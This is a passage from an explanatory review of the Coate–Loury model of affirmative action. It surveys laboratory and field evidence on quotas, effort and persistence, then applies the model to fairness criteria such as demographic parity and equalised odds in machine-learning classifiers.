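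The experimenters had to supply the bad history, so the experiment shows how a stereotype lasts but not how one begins. Coate and Loury's model doesn't explain how one begins either. The players also had a clearer record of the past than most job-seekers have, which probably made it easier for them to settle into the pattern.

Coate and Loury left open whether competition might help B's. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2017) added competition to the Coate–Loury setting and, according to Dianat and colleagues, found that discrimination emerged more easily and more forcefully than without it.

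Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) found that minority workers in French grocery stores performed worse under more biased managers. The evidence is valuable because the managers' bias was real. But it concerns performance on the job under a particular boss, whereas Coate and Loury's workers acquire a skill before they meet an employer. A biased manager might also give minority staff less help, which could lower their performance without changing how hard they try.

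### When a job offer encourages effort

Dianat and colleagues later paid firms to hire purple workers, and those workers invested more while the payments lasted. This does not contradict Coate and Loury, whose model rewards skill differently. In the green and purple game, skill is worth 400 points to a worker who is hired, so a worker who is certain to be hired has the strongest reason to invest. In the Coate–Loury model, skill only improves the chance of getting the job, so such a worker has no reason to invest.

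Many real skills help people both get a job and do it. Someone who learns a language before applying for a job abroad may do better in the interview and will also find the work easier. The more a skill helps people after they are hired, the less an easy hiring standard should discourage them from acquiring it. A test of the patronizing equilibrium therefore needs a game in which the only benefit of skill is a better chance of getting the job.

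### The Coate–Loury game with computerised employers

Kidd and colleagues built an experimental game from the three-result test. People played the B's and a computer played the firms, so the experimenters could set the firms' beliefs instead of waiting for other players to form them. The subjects invested more than the theory predicts, so their behavior was closer to the benign equilibrium, in which the stereotype disappears, than to the patronizing one.

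Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, used a similar design and added a case missing from the earlier experiment, in which the quota should reduce investment according to the model. Their subjects were 90 students at Deakin University in Melbourne, 30 in each of three versions of the experiment.

In every round, a subject saw a cost between 0 and 100 points and chose whether to pay it. The computer then drew a test result and assigned the subject to a task worth either 150 or 50 points. Each choice applied to ten such draws, which gave subjects more feedback. The instructions described the experiment as an investment game, without mentioning discrimination or quotas. Subjects played ten rounds without a quota, 15 with one, and ten more to test what happens after a quota ends.

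Under the quota, the computer set its belief about B's to the share of B's who had invested in the previous round, but never above the share of W's who had. It then gave the better task to as many failing B's as equal rates required. The table lists the resulting chances of getting the better task.

| Version | Before the quota, if the subject invests / does not | Under the quota, once beliefs settle, if the subject invests / does not | Predicted share investing, before → under |
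|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 10% / 0% | 100% / 60% | 10% → 40% |
| Patronizing | 10% / 0% | 100% / 80% | 10% → 20% |
| Worsening | 40% / 0% | 100% / 80% | 40% → 20% |

The better task is worth 100 points more than the other one, and the cost of investing is spread evenly between 0 and 100 points. The predicted share of subjects who invest therefore equals the chance of getting the better task after investing minus the chance without investing. In the worsening version, the quota gives subjects who don't invest an 80% chance of the better task, so investing is worth half as much as before.

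| Version | Share who invested before the quota | Share who invested under the quota | Last three rounds before | Last three rounds under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 45.0% | 50.9% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Patronizing | 41.0% | 35.6% | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Worsening | 59.0% | 45.8% | 63.3% | 37.8% |

Subjects invested more than predicted in every case. They invested less often when the cost was higher, but there was no clear cost above which they stopped. There should have been one if each subject was comparing the cost with the expected gain.

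Whether the quota lowered investment in the worsening version depends on the analysis. Average investment fell by 13 percentage points, or by 25 points when comparing only the last three rounds of each stage. The theory predicts a fall of 20 points. Feltovich and colleagues also estimated what subjects would have done if the old rules had continued, allowing for investment's tendency to decline during the session. By that estimate, the quota had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant, but from the fifth round on, the range of uncertainty also included the predicted fall.

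The same adjustment changes the result in the patronizing version from a fall to a significant rise, close to the predicted ten points. In the benign version it produces a lasting rise, although the averages for the last three rounds are the same in both stages. The adjustment matters most in the worsening version, where it is also hardest to judge. Before the quota, subjects in that version invested more in the last three rounds than over the whole stage, so the averages show no downward drift. But the averages also depend on the costs the subjects happened to draw. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the theory's most damaging prediction.

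### The certainty effect

*Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) is an earlier version of the study by Kidd and colleagues. It attributes the excess investment to a certainty effect, the tendency to value a sure thing more than its advantage in probability justifies. For example, many people would pay more to raise their chance of a prize from 80% to 100% than from 40% to 60%, although both add 20 percentage points.

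A patronizing quota offers such a step. In Feltovich and colleagues' patronizing version, a B worker who invests is sure to get the better task, while one who doesn't has an 80% chance of getting it. Someone who considers only expected points would give up as many as 20 points for that certainty. Someone who strongly dislikes the 20% risk of missing the better task might give up 35.

If enough people feel this way, the bad outcome could disappear. Suppose W's still invest at 80%, and every B would give up 10 points more for certainty than the expected gain justifies. The share of B's who invest then settles at about 34% instead of 20%. If they would give up slightly more than 20 points extra, there is no low resting point, and their investment rises to match that of the W's. Coate and Loury's result thus depends on workers treating an 80% chance as worth exactly four-fifths of a certainty.

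However, the certainty effect cannot explain most of what Feltovich and colleagues observed. In the benign and patronizing versions, subjects exceeded the predicted investment rate by more before the quota than under it. Before the quota, no outcome was certain and investing brought only a 10% chance of the better task, yet more than four in ten subjects invested.

Feltovich and colleagues suggest other causes, including optimism, a wish to do what the experimenter seemed to want, and the Hawthorne effect, in which people try harder because their conditions have changed or someone is watching. In five of the six cases where the rules changed, investment rose at first and the rise then tended to fade, which fits the Hawthorne effect.

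Part of the excess was also a sensible response to other people's behaviour. When more B's invest, the firm has to accept fewer failing B's to meet the quota, so investing becomes more worthwhile. In the last rounds of the worsening version, 38% of subjects invested, so by the model's formula investing was worth about 26 points instead of 20. This difference accounts for roughly a third of the excess.

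If real workers over-invest in the same way, as Feltovich and colleagues conjecture, quotas would work better than the model predicts. But students in a laboratory game may find it easy to be optimistic, because giving up an extra 20 points is a much smaller sacrifice than an extra year of training.

### Contests between schoolchildren

Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2010), in *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, ran a sudoku contest with 336 pupils aged 10 to 13 from two similar private schools in the same neighbourhood of Barcelona. Only one of the schools taught sudoku in its maths lessons. The researchers paired each pupil with an unknown rival in the same year at the other school, and whoever solved more small sudokus in 30 minutes won a seven-euro book voucher. The pupils thought the contest was an ordinary extracurricular activity.

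Some pupils from the untrained school received a bonus. Depending on the group, it was a head start of 20 or eight puzzles, or an extra puzzle for every one or every two they solved. Untrained pupils would have won 23% of all possible pairings without a bonus and 51% with one.

Calsamiglia and colleagues estimate that the bonus led untrained pupils to solve about four more puzzles, compared with an average of 23 without it, after allowing for ability, age, sex and school grades. Even those with a head start of 20 puzzles, nearly as many as they could expect to solve, worked harder. The effect was about the same for all four types of bonus, although a proportional bonus increases the reward for solving one more puzzle and a head start does not. The pupils probably did not calculate closely, perhaps because they had little idea how well they would do.

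The contest lowered the winners' average performance by 6.5% in the younger year and 8.2% in the older one. Comparisons of the groups that did not adjust for ability generally found no significant differences in effort, so the evidence for gains in effort is weaker than the evidence for a change in who won.

*Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment* reports an experiment in which Cotton, Hickman and Price paid students according to how they ranked in a maths exam and tracked how much they studied for it. They designed the contest to imitate competition for college places on a small scale, with a preference for a disadvantaged group. Most of the disadvantaged students studied more and scored higher under the preference. Cotton, Hickman and Price attribute this to weaker "discouragement effects", which arise when people stop trying because they see little chance of winning.

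*Another Study Fails to Justify Affirmative Action* (2014), an opinion piece on the website Minding the Campus, found the research unpersuasive because the students were fifth to eighth graders in Utah and because American courts would not approve such a policy. The legal objection has no bearing on how the students behaved. Their age matters more, because a short contest for money may not predict how teenagers prepare over several years for a college they may never have seen.

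### How far a person is from the cut-off

A lower standard strengthens some people's incentive and weakens others'. Suppose that, without studying, a student is equally likely to score anywhere within ten points of their usual exam mark, and that studying adds five points. The table shows how much studying raises a student's chance of a college place under two cut-offs.

| Usual mark | Extra chance from studying if the cut-off is 70 | Extra chance from studying if the cut-off is 60 |
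|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 25% |
| 60 | 25% | 25% |
| 70 | 25% | 0% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% |

When the cut-off falls from 70 to 60, a student who usually scores 50 gains a reason to study, because a place is now within reach. A student who usually scores 70 loses that reason, because the place is now safe. Students at either end of the scale are unaffected. Whether the group as a whole studies more depends on how many of its members usually score near 50 and how many near 70.

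In Coate and Loury's model, workers do not know in advance how they are likely to score, so the same logic applies to a whole group at once. Below ŝ, lowering the standard discourages investment. In a theoretical paper on competition for college places and jobs, Hickman and Price similarly conclude that the incentive to invest depends substantially on the strength of one's competitors.

This reasoning fits most disadvantaged contestants, who started well behind, but it does not fit the pupils with sudoku training in Barcelona. A bonus for their rivals raised the number of puzzles they needed to solve to win. According to the table, that should have pushed the strongest to work harder and led the weakest to give up. Calsamiglia and colleagues found the reverse. They estimated that when rivals had a bonus, a trained pupil who had solved three puzzles in the practice round solved about four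 more in the contest, while one who had solved six solved about two fewer. The strongest pupils may already have been working near their limit, which would explain why they did not improve but not why they did slightly worse.

### College admissions in the United States

American courts and voters have allowed racial preferences at some times and banned them at others, so economists can study students making real decisions about school. In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) studied a Supreme Court ruling that let universities in three states use such preferences again. In national SAT data, they found positive effects for both white students and underrepresented minorities. In detailed school records from Texas, they found that the racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed.

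Among minority students, the improvements were concentrated in the top half of the test-score distribution, where, according to Akhtari and colleagues, the reward for working harder rose most. Students with very low scores were probably still too far from admission for the ruling to matter. This pattern is more informative than the average rise because it links the size of students' responses to the size of their incentives.

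Antonovics and Backes (2014), in *The Effect of Banning Affirmative Action on Human Capital Accumulation*, studied whether SAT scores or high school grades fell, or the racial gap in either widened, after the University of California stopped using racial preferences in 1998. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in affected students' outcomes with the change in other students' outcomes over the same period. Achievement changed very little.

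If preferences encourage minority students to work, removing them should have done some harm. But the two findings do not necessarily conflict. An average over all college-bound students can hide changes among those near a selective university's cut-off, some of whom may have studied harder after the ban while others gave up. Antonovics and Backes also looked only at college-bound students, so they could not have detected the effect on anyone whom the ban persuaded not to apply. The Texas result may also depend on features of that state's schools and universities that California did not share.

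### Why a rise in effort does not refute the model

None of these school studies found that preferences made the favoured group as a whole work less. This counts against the claim that preferences always breed complacency, but Coate and Loury did not make that claim. In their model, a quota can raise or lower investment. Under Proposition 2, effort should rise where a group initially faces a standard too high for investing to be worthwhile.

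To contradict the model, a researcher would have to measure the chances of success with and without the skill, predict from them that effort will fall, and then find that it doesn't. Feltovich and colleagues came closest with their worsening version, where they set the chances themselves. This is hard to do with real admissions, because economists can rarely observe how more or less preparation would have changed a student's chance of getting in.

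The policies also differ from Coate and Loury's quota. A college that gives some weight to race still rejects applicants with poor records, which preserves much of the reward for studying, whereas the patronizing equilibrium requires an employer to accept people who have clearly failed. The amount of help also mattered in a 1992 laboratory tournament that Calsamiglia and colleagues mention. Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt gave some subjects higher costs of effort than their rivals and then compensated them for it. Performance rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the size of the disadvantage and of the help.

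## Whether the gains last after the policy ends

Coate and Loury originally asked whether a temporary policy can have permanent effects. To answer this, researchers need policies that have ended, and governments seldom end them in a way that allows a clean comparison. Of the few studies that exist, some follow employment and others follow beliefs or effort, and these outcomes do not always change together.

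### Paying firms, then stopping

The green and purple experiment by Dianat and colleagues had 268 participants and four stages. In the first stage, which lasted ten rounds, investing cost purple workers 600 points and green workers 200. In the second, also ten rounds, it cost all workers 200. In the third, the experimenters paid firms for each purple worker they hired, and in the last ten rounds the payments stopped.

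The payment was 200 points for ten rounds in some sessions, 900 for ten rounds in others, and 200 for twenty rounds in the rest. With a payment of 200, a firm should hire a purple worker if it thinks at least half of purple workers invest, instead of two-thirds. With a payment of 900, a firm gains 100 points even by hiring a purple worker who has not invested. The table gives rates for green workers first and purple workers second.

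| Payment | Rate | Unequal costs | Equal costs | During the payment | After the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 for 10 rounds | Hired | 91% / 14% | 89% / 52% | 73% / 70% | 72% / 42% |
| | Invested | 90% / 7% | 86% / 50% | 76% / 65% | 80% / 48% |
| 900 for 10 rounds | Hired | 90% / 17% | 90% / 54% | 72% / 86% | 78% / 52% |
| | Invested | 92% / 14% | 89% / 58% | 78% / 69% | 83% / 59% |
| 200 for 20 rounds | Hired | 84% / 10% | 83% / 63% | 69% / 85% | 71% / 63% |
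| | Invested | 88% / 5% | 83% / 75% | 74% / 88% | 80% / 67% |

While the payments lasted, firms hired purple workers about as often as green ones, or more often. When the payments stopped, the old pattern came back. The strongest evidence comes from the sessions with a payment of 900, where ten rounds of advantage did not undo the effect of ten rounds of equally strong disadvantage. That payment made hiring purple workers profitable whether or not they invested, just as the first stage had made investing unprofitable for them whether or not firms hired them.

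Part of the convergence came from green workers doing worse. With the short payment of 200, the hiring gap narrowed from 37 percentage points to 3. Firms hired purple workers 18 points more often and green workers 16 points less often, although the payment gave firms no reason to turn green workers away.

Dianat and colleagues conclude that a longer policy has somewhat more lasting effects, but the evidence for this is thin. After the twenty-round payment ended, firms hired 63% of purple workers, the same share as before it began. The hiring gap was smaller than before only because firms were hiring fewer green workers, and the investment gap had grown. Those sessions also began with less discrimination than the others, which makes the two harder to compare, though Dianat and colleagues found similar results after dropping the three sessions with the least discrimination.

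### Beliefs that lag behind behaviour

In every round the experimenters also asked firms how likely it was that the worker had invested, and rewarded accurate answers. Firms' estimates for purple workers jumped when costs became equal, then rose only slightly during the payments. Dianat and colleagues calculated that, with the same beliefs but no money, firms in the payment stage would have hired purple workers in 42% of meetings in the version with the short payment of 200, 47% with the short payment of 900 and 67% with the long payment. So most of the extra hiring in the two short versions was a response to the money.

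The design may have slowed the change in beliefs. The running average on everyone's screen covered all earlier rounds, including the ten in which purple workers had no reason to invest. The rates in the table imply that when the payments ended, the average for purple workers was about 41%, 47% and 64% in the three versions. All are below the two-thirds that firms need, even though 88% of purple workers had invested during the long payment. Participants expected more purple workers to invest than this average suggested. But real employers also remember the past, and some may rely on it after it is out of date.

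Slow changes in belief matter in Coate and Loury's model too. Their revision process assumes that employers fully adopt the share of qualified B's they found in the last round. In the smooth example where the quota succeeds, employers start out believing that no B is qualified, and the regulator can lift the quota after two rounds, once their belief has passed the dividing line of 62.5%. If employers instead moved only a quarter of the way towards each new finding, their belief would take eight rounds to pass the line. By the fourth round 65% of B's would already be qualified, so a regulator who tested the workers herself might think it safe to lift the quota. But employers would still put the share at about 41%, and without the quota they would set a standard so high that B's investment would collapse.

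The experiment cannot test for patronizing because in this game, unlike in the Coate–Loury model, being certain of a job strengthens the incentive to invest. It does show that even when a policy encourages investment, the gains can disappear after the policy ends if employers change their beliefs too slowly.

### More effort and fewer jobs

Feltovich and colleagues, who did build patronizing into their game, also ran ten rounds after lifting the quota. The table compares the last three rounds under the quota with the last three of those ten.

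| Version | Predicted share investing, under → after | Observed share, under → after |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 40% → 40% | 43.3% → 46.7% |
| Patronizing | 20% → 10% | 26.7% → 27.8% |
| Worsening | 20% → 40% | 37.8% → 50.0% |

After allowing for trends over the session, Feltovich and colleagues found no significant change in investment in the benign version. In the patronizing version, investment rose temporarily, although the theory predicted a fall. In the worsening version, it rose and stayed higher, which fits Coate and Loury's account well, since ending a patronizing quota restores the reward for investing.

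Investment rose after the policy was removed in this experiment and fell in the green and purple one. Dianat and colleagues attribute the difference to the incentives, and the two results do not conflict. The rise does not mean that the workers were better off. If B's in the worsening version invest as predicted, the share who get the better task falls from 84% under the quota to 16% afterwards, so ending the policy raises effort but reduces access to better jobs.

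Because a computer played the firms, the experiment shows how workers respond to changed chances but not whether employers would keep their old beliefs, which is what mattered for Dianat and colleagues.

### Firms that stopped being federal contractors

The largest body of field evidence comes from Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson issued in 1965. It required firms with sizeable federal contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Firms often gain and lose contracts, so some were under the rule only briefly.

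In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used this turnover to follow private workplaces from 1978 to 2004. Before a firm's first contract, the black share of employees at its workplaces followed the same trend as at workplaces that never came under the rule. The share began to rise after the first contract and was about 0.8 percentage points higher five years later. Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the American workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between black and white people.

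After a firm lost its last contract, the black share kept rising, though the pace slowed from roughly 0.32 percentage points a year to 0.17. The share rose about 0.8 points more over the next five years, and the gain was still visible more than a decade later. Earlier researchers had usually compared current contractors with everyone else. That method treats former contractors as untouched by the policy, so it understates the policy's effect if gains persist.

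Miller found little sign that firms kept up their efforts because they hoped for another contract. Former contractors were about as likely to win a future contract as firms that had never held one, and those that did win one had shown no more persistence than those that did not. Many workplaces shrank after losing a contract, which could have changed the mix of staff, but the black share rose in both growing and shrinking workplaces.

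Miller's preferred explanation is that the rule led firms to get better at judging applicants, by training personnel staff, developing job tests, or building links with schools and employment agencies. In the earlier example of Phelps's formula, an applicant who scores 70 gets an estimate of 60 on the noisier test and 66 on the better one. A firm that hires at 62 and above would hire this applicant only after improving its test. Since the firm has already paid for the better test, it has no reason to stop using it when the contract ends.

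This is good evidence that a temporary policy can have lasting effects on employment. As Miller points out, though, it is weak evidence about Coate and Loury's mechanism, because one firm coming under the rule or leaving it barely changes what workers expect from the whole market. Miller observed neither beliefs nor effort, and could not rule out that employers had revised their opinion of black workers.

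The rule was also much less strict than an equal-rate quota. The government audited about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004 and had barred only 43 companies from federal business by 2001. In an earlier study that Miller summarises, Miller and Segal found that when police departments' court-imposed hiring quotas from the 1970s ended, the black share stopped growing but did not fall.

The contractor rule seems to have stopped working by the 2000s. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applied a method based on Miller's to Census data for 2000 to 2014. Winning a contract had no effect on hiring or on any minority group's share of employment, and randomly chosen audits made no difference. Audited firms seem to have complied on paper without changing much, so there were no gains that could last as they did in Miller's period.

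### A whole state at once

A statewide ban is closer to the policy change in Coate and Loury's model, because it can change what every worker in the state expects. Proposition 209, which California voters passed in 1996, ended affirmative action by the state. Feltovich and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Myers, which found that minority employment in California then fell sharply relative to the rest of the country.

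This drop in employment is the opposite of Miller's result and is what a patronizing equilibrium would predict, but it has other possible causes. Employers who disliked minority workers would also hire fewer of them once the policy ended, and so would employers who had recruited more widely only because the state expected it. Employment figures can't separate these explanations. The nearest Californian evidence on effort is the small change in school achievement that Antonovics and Backes found after the state's university dropped racial preferences, but it concerns teenagers applying to college rather than workers.

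### Reserved seats in Indian villages

India provides a cleaner test of whether experience changes beliefs. In West Bengal, village councillors elect a chief, and since 1998 the state has reserved a third of the chief posts for women at each election. A rule based on the councils' serial numbers decides which posts are reserved, so the choice is effectively random. A post reserved in one election may be open to men again in the next.

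Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2009), in *Powerful Women*, studied whether women kept winning the post of council chief once it was no longer reserved for them. In May 2008, women won 18.5% of the open posts in councils that had reserved the post at both previous elections, compared with 11% in councils that had never reserved it. In one district, women also won 10.7% of ordinary council seats where the chief's post had twice been reserved and 4.9% elsewhere, according to J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty policy.

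There was no sign of a gain after a single reserved term. In the same district, councils where the post had been reserved only in 1998 chose a woman 14% of the time in 2003, compared with 16% where it had never been reserved. These groups are small, though, with 36 and 74 councils.

To measure beliefs, the researchers played villagers the same recorded speech by a leader, in a male voice for half of them and a female voice for the rest. Men in villages that had never had a reserved post rated the male leader as more effective. In villages with a current or past reservation, that difference disappeared, and men also linked women with leadership more readily in a computer test of quick associations. But men and women still said they would rather have a male leader, and if anything the men's dislike of female leaders grew.

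This separates men's beliefs from their tastes, which employment figures mix together. Reservation changed men's beliefs about women's ability but not their tastes, and women still gained at the polls. The recordings also rule out the possibility that voters' opinions improved only because better women were coming forward. They don't show whether the reservations made women prepare more or less for office. Beaman and colleagues mention Coate and Loury's argument that leaders who expect voters to think them incompetent may work less hard, but only as a possibility.

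### When employers have too little data

The villagers seem to have started with a mistaken belief, which they corrected after seeing women lead, whereas employers in the Coate–Loury model start with a correct one. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) develops a theory of mistaken beliefs using a bandit model, named after the slot machine. Firms learn only about the people they hire, just as a gambler learns only about the machines he plays.

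In their model the two groups are equally skilled, but firms have to learn how to read an applicant's record. They learn this separately for each group because a recommendation letter or an exam score may mean different things in each. All firms share the results of past hires. If the first few hires from the smaller group happen to do badly, firms underrate the whole group, stop hiring from it, and never collect the data that would correct the error.

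Suppose that every vacancy attracts one B and some number of W's, that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that a person's skill equals the score on average. A few unlucky early hires have convinced firms that a B's skill is only half the score. If there is one W per vacancy, the B still looks better a quarter of the time, so firms hire B's fairly often and soon discover their mistake. If there are ten W's, the B's halved score beats all of theirs in fewer than one vacancy in 11,000, compared with one in 11 if firms read the scores correctly. Komiyama and Noda prove more generally that firms tend to correct the error when the groups are equal in number, but that with a modest imbalance there is a substantial chance they never do.

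No single firm has a reason to correct this, because hiring a B looks like a loss and most of the benefit of the information goes to other firms. Every firm here has the same data and makes the same mistake, which answers Aigner and Cain's objection that firms that misjudge people should lose out to firms that do not.

Komiyama and Noda propose a government hiring subsidy to address firms' lack of information. A firm that hires an applicant would receive the difference between firms' best estimate of that person's skill and the highest estimate consistent with the data. The subsidy is large for a group about which little is known, and it shrinks with each new hire. In their preferred version, it stops once firms know enough that ordinary variation between applicants will lead them to keep hiring some B's. The total subsidy then hardly grows with the number of firms.

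They also study the Rooney Rule, a practice from American football that requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. The rule corrects the mistake if interviews reveal enough. But when W's are numerous, the second-best W is often stronger than the best B, and the rule keeps that W out of the final two. In simulations with 1,000 vacancies, dropping the rule after the first 100 led to fairer hiring and better hires.

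This all assumes that skills are fixed. Komiyama and Noda note that if workers could choose whether to invest, the mistaken belief would discourage B's and make the harm worse. The remedy would also be less certain to work, because the belief might have become true by the time firms had gathered enough data to test it. Under Coate and Loury's patronizing quota, firms collect plenty of data about B's and correctly conclude that fewer of them are qualified.

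A regulator could try to tell the two cases apart by comparing new hires' performance with employers' predictions. If hires keep doing better than predicted, that suggests employers were underrating the group. This is a hopeful sign, but it doesn't guarantee that the gains will last. In one variant of the three-result test, B's kept doing slightly better than employers expected, yet the gain disappeared when the quota ended.

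### American law since 2023

In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the Supreme Court expected racial preferences in admissions to be unnecessary in 25 years. The Court ended them after 20, when it ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023). It objected partly to the programmes' duration. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that both universities admitted their programmes had no "sunset" date, according to the legal news site SCOTUSblog. If Coate and Loury are right, a university may be unable to name such a date honestly, because whether a preference can safely end depends on how applicants and admissions officers have responded to it.

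Employment followed in January 2025, when President Donald Trump signed *Ending Illegal Discrimination and Restoring Merit-Based Opportunity* (Federal Register, 2025). The order revoked Executive Order 11246, the rule that Miller studied, and four later orders. It also told the enforcement office to stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action, according to APTA, an association of American public transport bodies. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination, still applies. A June 2026 brief by the National Partnership for Women & Families (2026), an advocacy group, describes the contractor rule in the past tense.

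The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the change as a step towards "colorblind equality before the law". A colour-blind rule is still as hard to enforce as it was when Coate and Loury set it aside.

The revocation is too recent for a five-year comparison like Miller's. When one becomes possible, it will differ usefully from his because the rule ended for every contractor at once, which could change what workers expect across the market. The black share at former contractors should hold steady if firms had built better ways of judging applicants, and fall if they had only been meeting a target. The evidence from 2000 to 2014 suggests a third possibility, that the rule had so little effect by then that the effect of removing it will be hard to detect.

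## Demographic parity in machine-made decisions

American contractors no longer have to aim for proportional hiring, but computer scientists study much the same requirement as a test of whether a program treats groups fairly. Banks, employers and universities use programs called classifiers, which learn from past records to predict which applicants are likely to succeed. A typical classifier gives each applicant a score and accepts everyone above a cut-off, as employers do in the Coate–Loury model.

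Researchers have proposed several definitions of fairness for such programs. Most compared them on fixed data, as if applicants would behave the same way under any rule. Komiyama and Shimao (2018), in *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome*, objected that applicants change their behaviour when the policy changes, and adapted Coate and Loury's model to describe that response.

### Translating the model

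| Coate and Loury's model | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Signal, θ | Score |
| Standard, s | Threshold |
| Share of a group that is qualified, π | Base rate, prevalence or qualification rate |
| Chance that a qualified worker gets the good job, 1 − F_q(s) | True-positive rate (TPR) |
| Chance that an unqualified worker gets it, 1 − F_u(s) | False-positive rate (FPR) |
| Equal acceptance rates | Demographic parity, or statistical parity |

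The last row has other names too. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) lists equal acceptance rate, group fairness and benchmarking.

In these terms, a worker's expected gain from becoming qualified is

β = ω(TPR − FPR),

and the share of a group that gets the good job is

π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR = FPR + π(TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity equalizes acceptance rates across groups, but effort depends on the difference between a group's true-positive and false-positive rates. An employer can satisfy parity by raising the false-positive rate of the less qualified group, which shrinks that group's reward for becoming qualified unless its true-positive rate rises by as much.

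In the patronizing equilibrium of the three-result test, the true-positive rate is 100% for both groups, but the false-positive rate is 20% for W's and 37% for B's. B's therefore gain less by investing, even though both groups have equal acceptance rates.

### Equalised odds

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed a different requirement, equalised odds, under which both groups must have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. The difference between the two rates is then also the same for both groups, so everyone has the same incentive to invest. If the groups also have the same distribution of costs, the same share of each invests. Komiyama and Shimao use this argument to prove that no equilibrium under equalised odds has unequal effort. Since π, TPR and FPR are all equal across the groups, acceptance rates are equal too, and demographic parity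 holds without being imposed.

Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed a weaker version, equality of opportunity, which equalises only the true-positive rates. This rule does not protect the incentive to become qualified. In the patronizing equilibrium above, employers accept every qualified person from both groups, so the outcome satisfies both equality of opportunity and demographic parity. The harm comes entirely through the false-positive rate, which neither rule controls.

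Equalised odds is harder to check than parity. A regulator can verify parity by comparing acceptance rates across groups, but verifying equalised odds requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified. A bank, for example, never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid. Liu and colleagues note that a decision-maker could accept a small number of applicants at random to learn their outcomes, but they still consider the missing information a large problem in practice.

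Equalised odds does not guarantee high effort either. It gives both groups equal incentives, but those incentives can both be zero if employers come to believe that nobody in either group is qualified.

### The colour-blind rule again

If a test works the same way for both groups, a single threshold gives them the same true-positive and false-positive rates, so equalised odds amounts to the colour-blind rule. When a program's score alone determines the decision, an auditor can run an application twice with only the group changed and compare the scores. This greatly weakens Coate and Loury's objection that nobody can enforce the colour-blind rule.

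But Coate and Loury also assumed that a signal means the same for a B as for a W. Komiyama and Shimao drop this assumption and give two examples in which a single threshold leads to unequal effort.

In one, the test is equally accurate for both groups, but the minority's scores are 10 points higher. Unqualified people in the majority score 0 on average and qualified people score 1, with a standard deviation of 1. The minority's averages are 10 and 11. If the majority is large enough to determine the threshold and the threshold settles near 0.5, about 69% of qualified and 31% of unqualified majority applicants pass, so their incentive to invest is 0.38ω. Almost everyone in the minority passes, qualified or not, so they have no reason to invest. The auditor who changed only the group on each application would find nothing wrong.

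In the other example, scores are much noisier for one group. Qualified people average 0.5 and unqualified people average −0.5 in both groups, but the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 10 in the other. At a threshold of 0, the incentive is 0.38ω for the first group and only 0.04ω for the second.

These two problems need different remedies. A separate threshold of 10.5 for the minority would correct for shifted scores, but using it requires knowing each applicant's group, which a colour-blind rule forbids. No threshold can correct for noisy scores, because they give too little information about the minority applicants, so the employer needs a better test.

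Removing the group label may not make a program colour-blind, because other inputs, such as a postcode or a school, may be correlated with group membership. A program that learns from past records can pick up those correlations without anyone intending it.

### What equalised odds can cost

Komiyama and Shimao compared the rules on real scores by simulating a company's hiring with data from a United States survey of young people, 2,028 of them white and 782 black. They counted people as qualified if their grade average was at least 3.0 on the American four-point scale. The company could not see grades, so its classifier predicted them from school records, attitudes, friends' behaviour and location. Komiyama and Shimao derived the payoffs from differences in average income in 2015 and assumed that people responded to them as in Coate and Loury's model. The table gives the best equilibrium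 under each rule, with welfare in dollars per applicant.

| Rule | Gap between the groups' shares making the effort | Total welfare | Company's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 2,339 | 1,614 |
| Colour-blind | 8.8% | 2,305 | 1,597 |
| Demographic parity | 12.8% | 2,411 | 1,565 |
| Equalised odds | 0% | 1,412 | 1,004 |

Demographic parity widened the gap in effort by three percentage points. It also raised total welfare slightly, although Komiyama and Shimao write in their introduction that all three rules tend to lower it. They attribute such gains to the stricter threshold that parity imposes on the favoured group, which can make its members work harder.

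Equalised odds removed the gap but lowered welfare by about 40%. The classifier predicted white people's grades better than black people's, probably because it learned by minimising total error and most of the people in the data were white. Adjusting its output can't make it more accurate for black applicants, so the company has to make it less accurate for white ones to equalise the odds.

Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified W's, but 70% of qualified and 30% of unqualified B's. The company can equalise the odds by deciding a third of W applications by coin toss, which brings the W rates to 70% and 30%. If the job is worth 1 and the cost of investing is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of W's who invest falls from 60% to 40%. The B share stays at 40%, so the groups become equal without any B gaining anything.

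Better information about B's would raise their effort to the level of the W's. The simulation left out that possibility because it held the data fixed. It also assumed how people respond instead of observing it, so its dollar figures illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it for any real company.

### One rule or two

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a decision-maker repeatedly updates a single rule for groups whose qualifications show in different ways. They found that equality between the groups can be an unstable equilibrium even when the groups are the same size and have the same costs.

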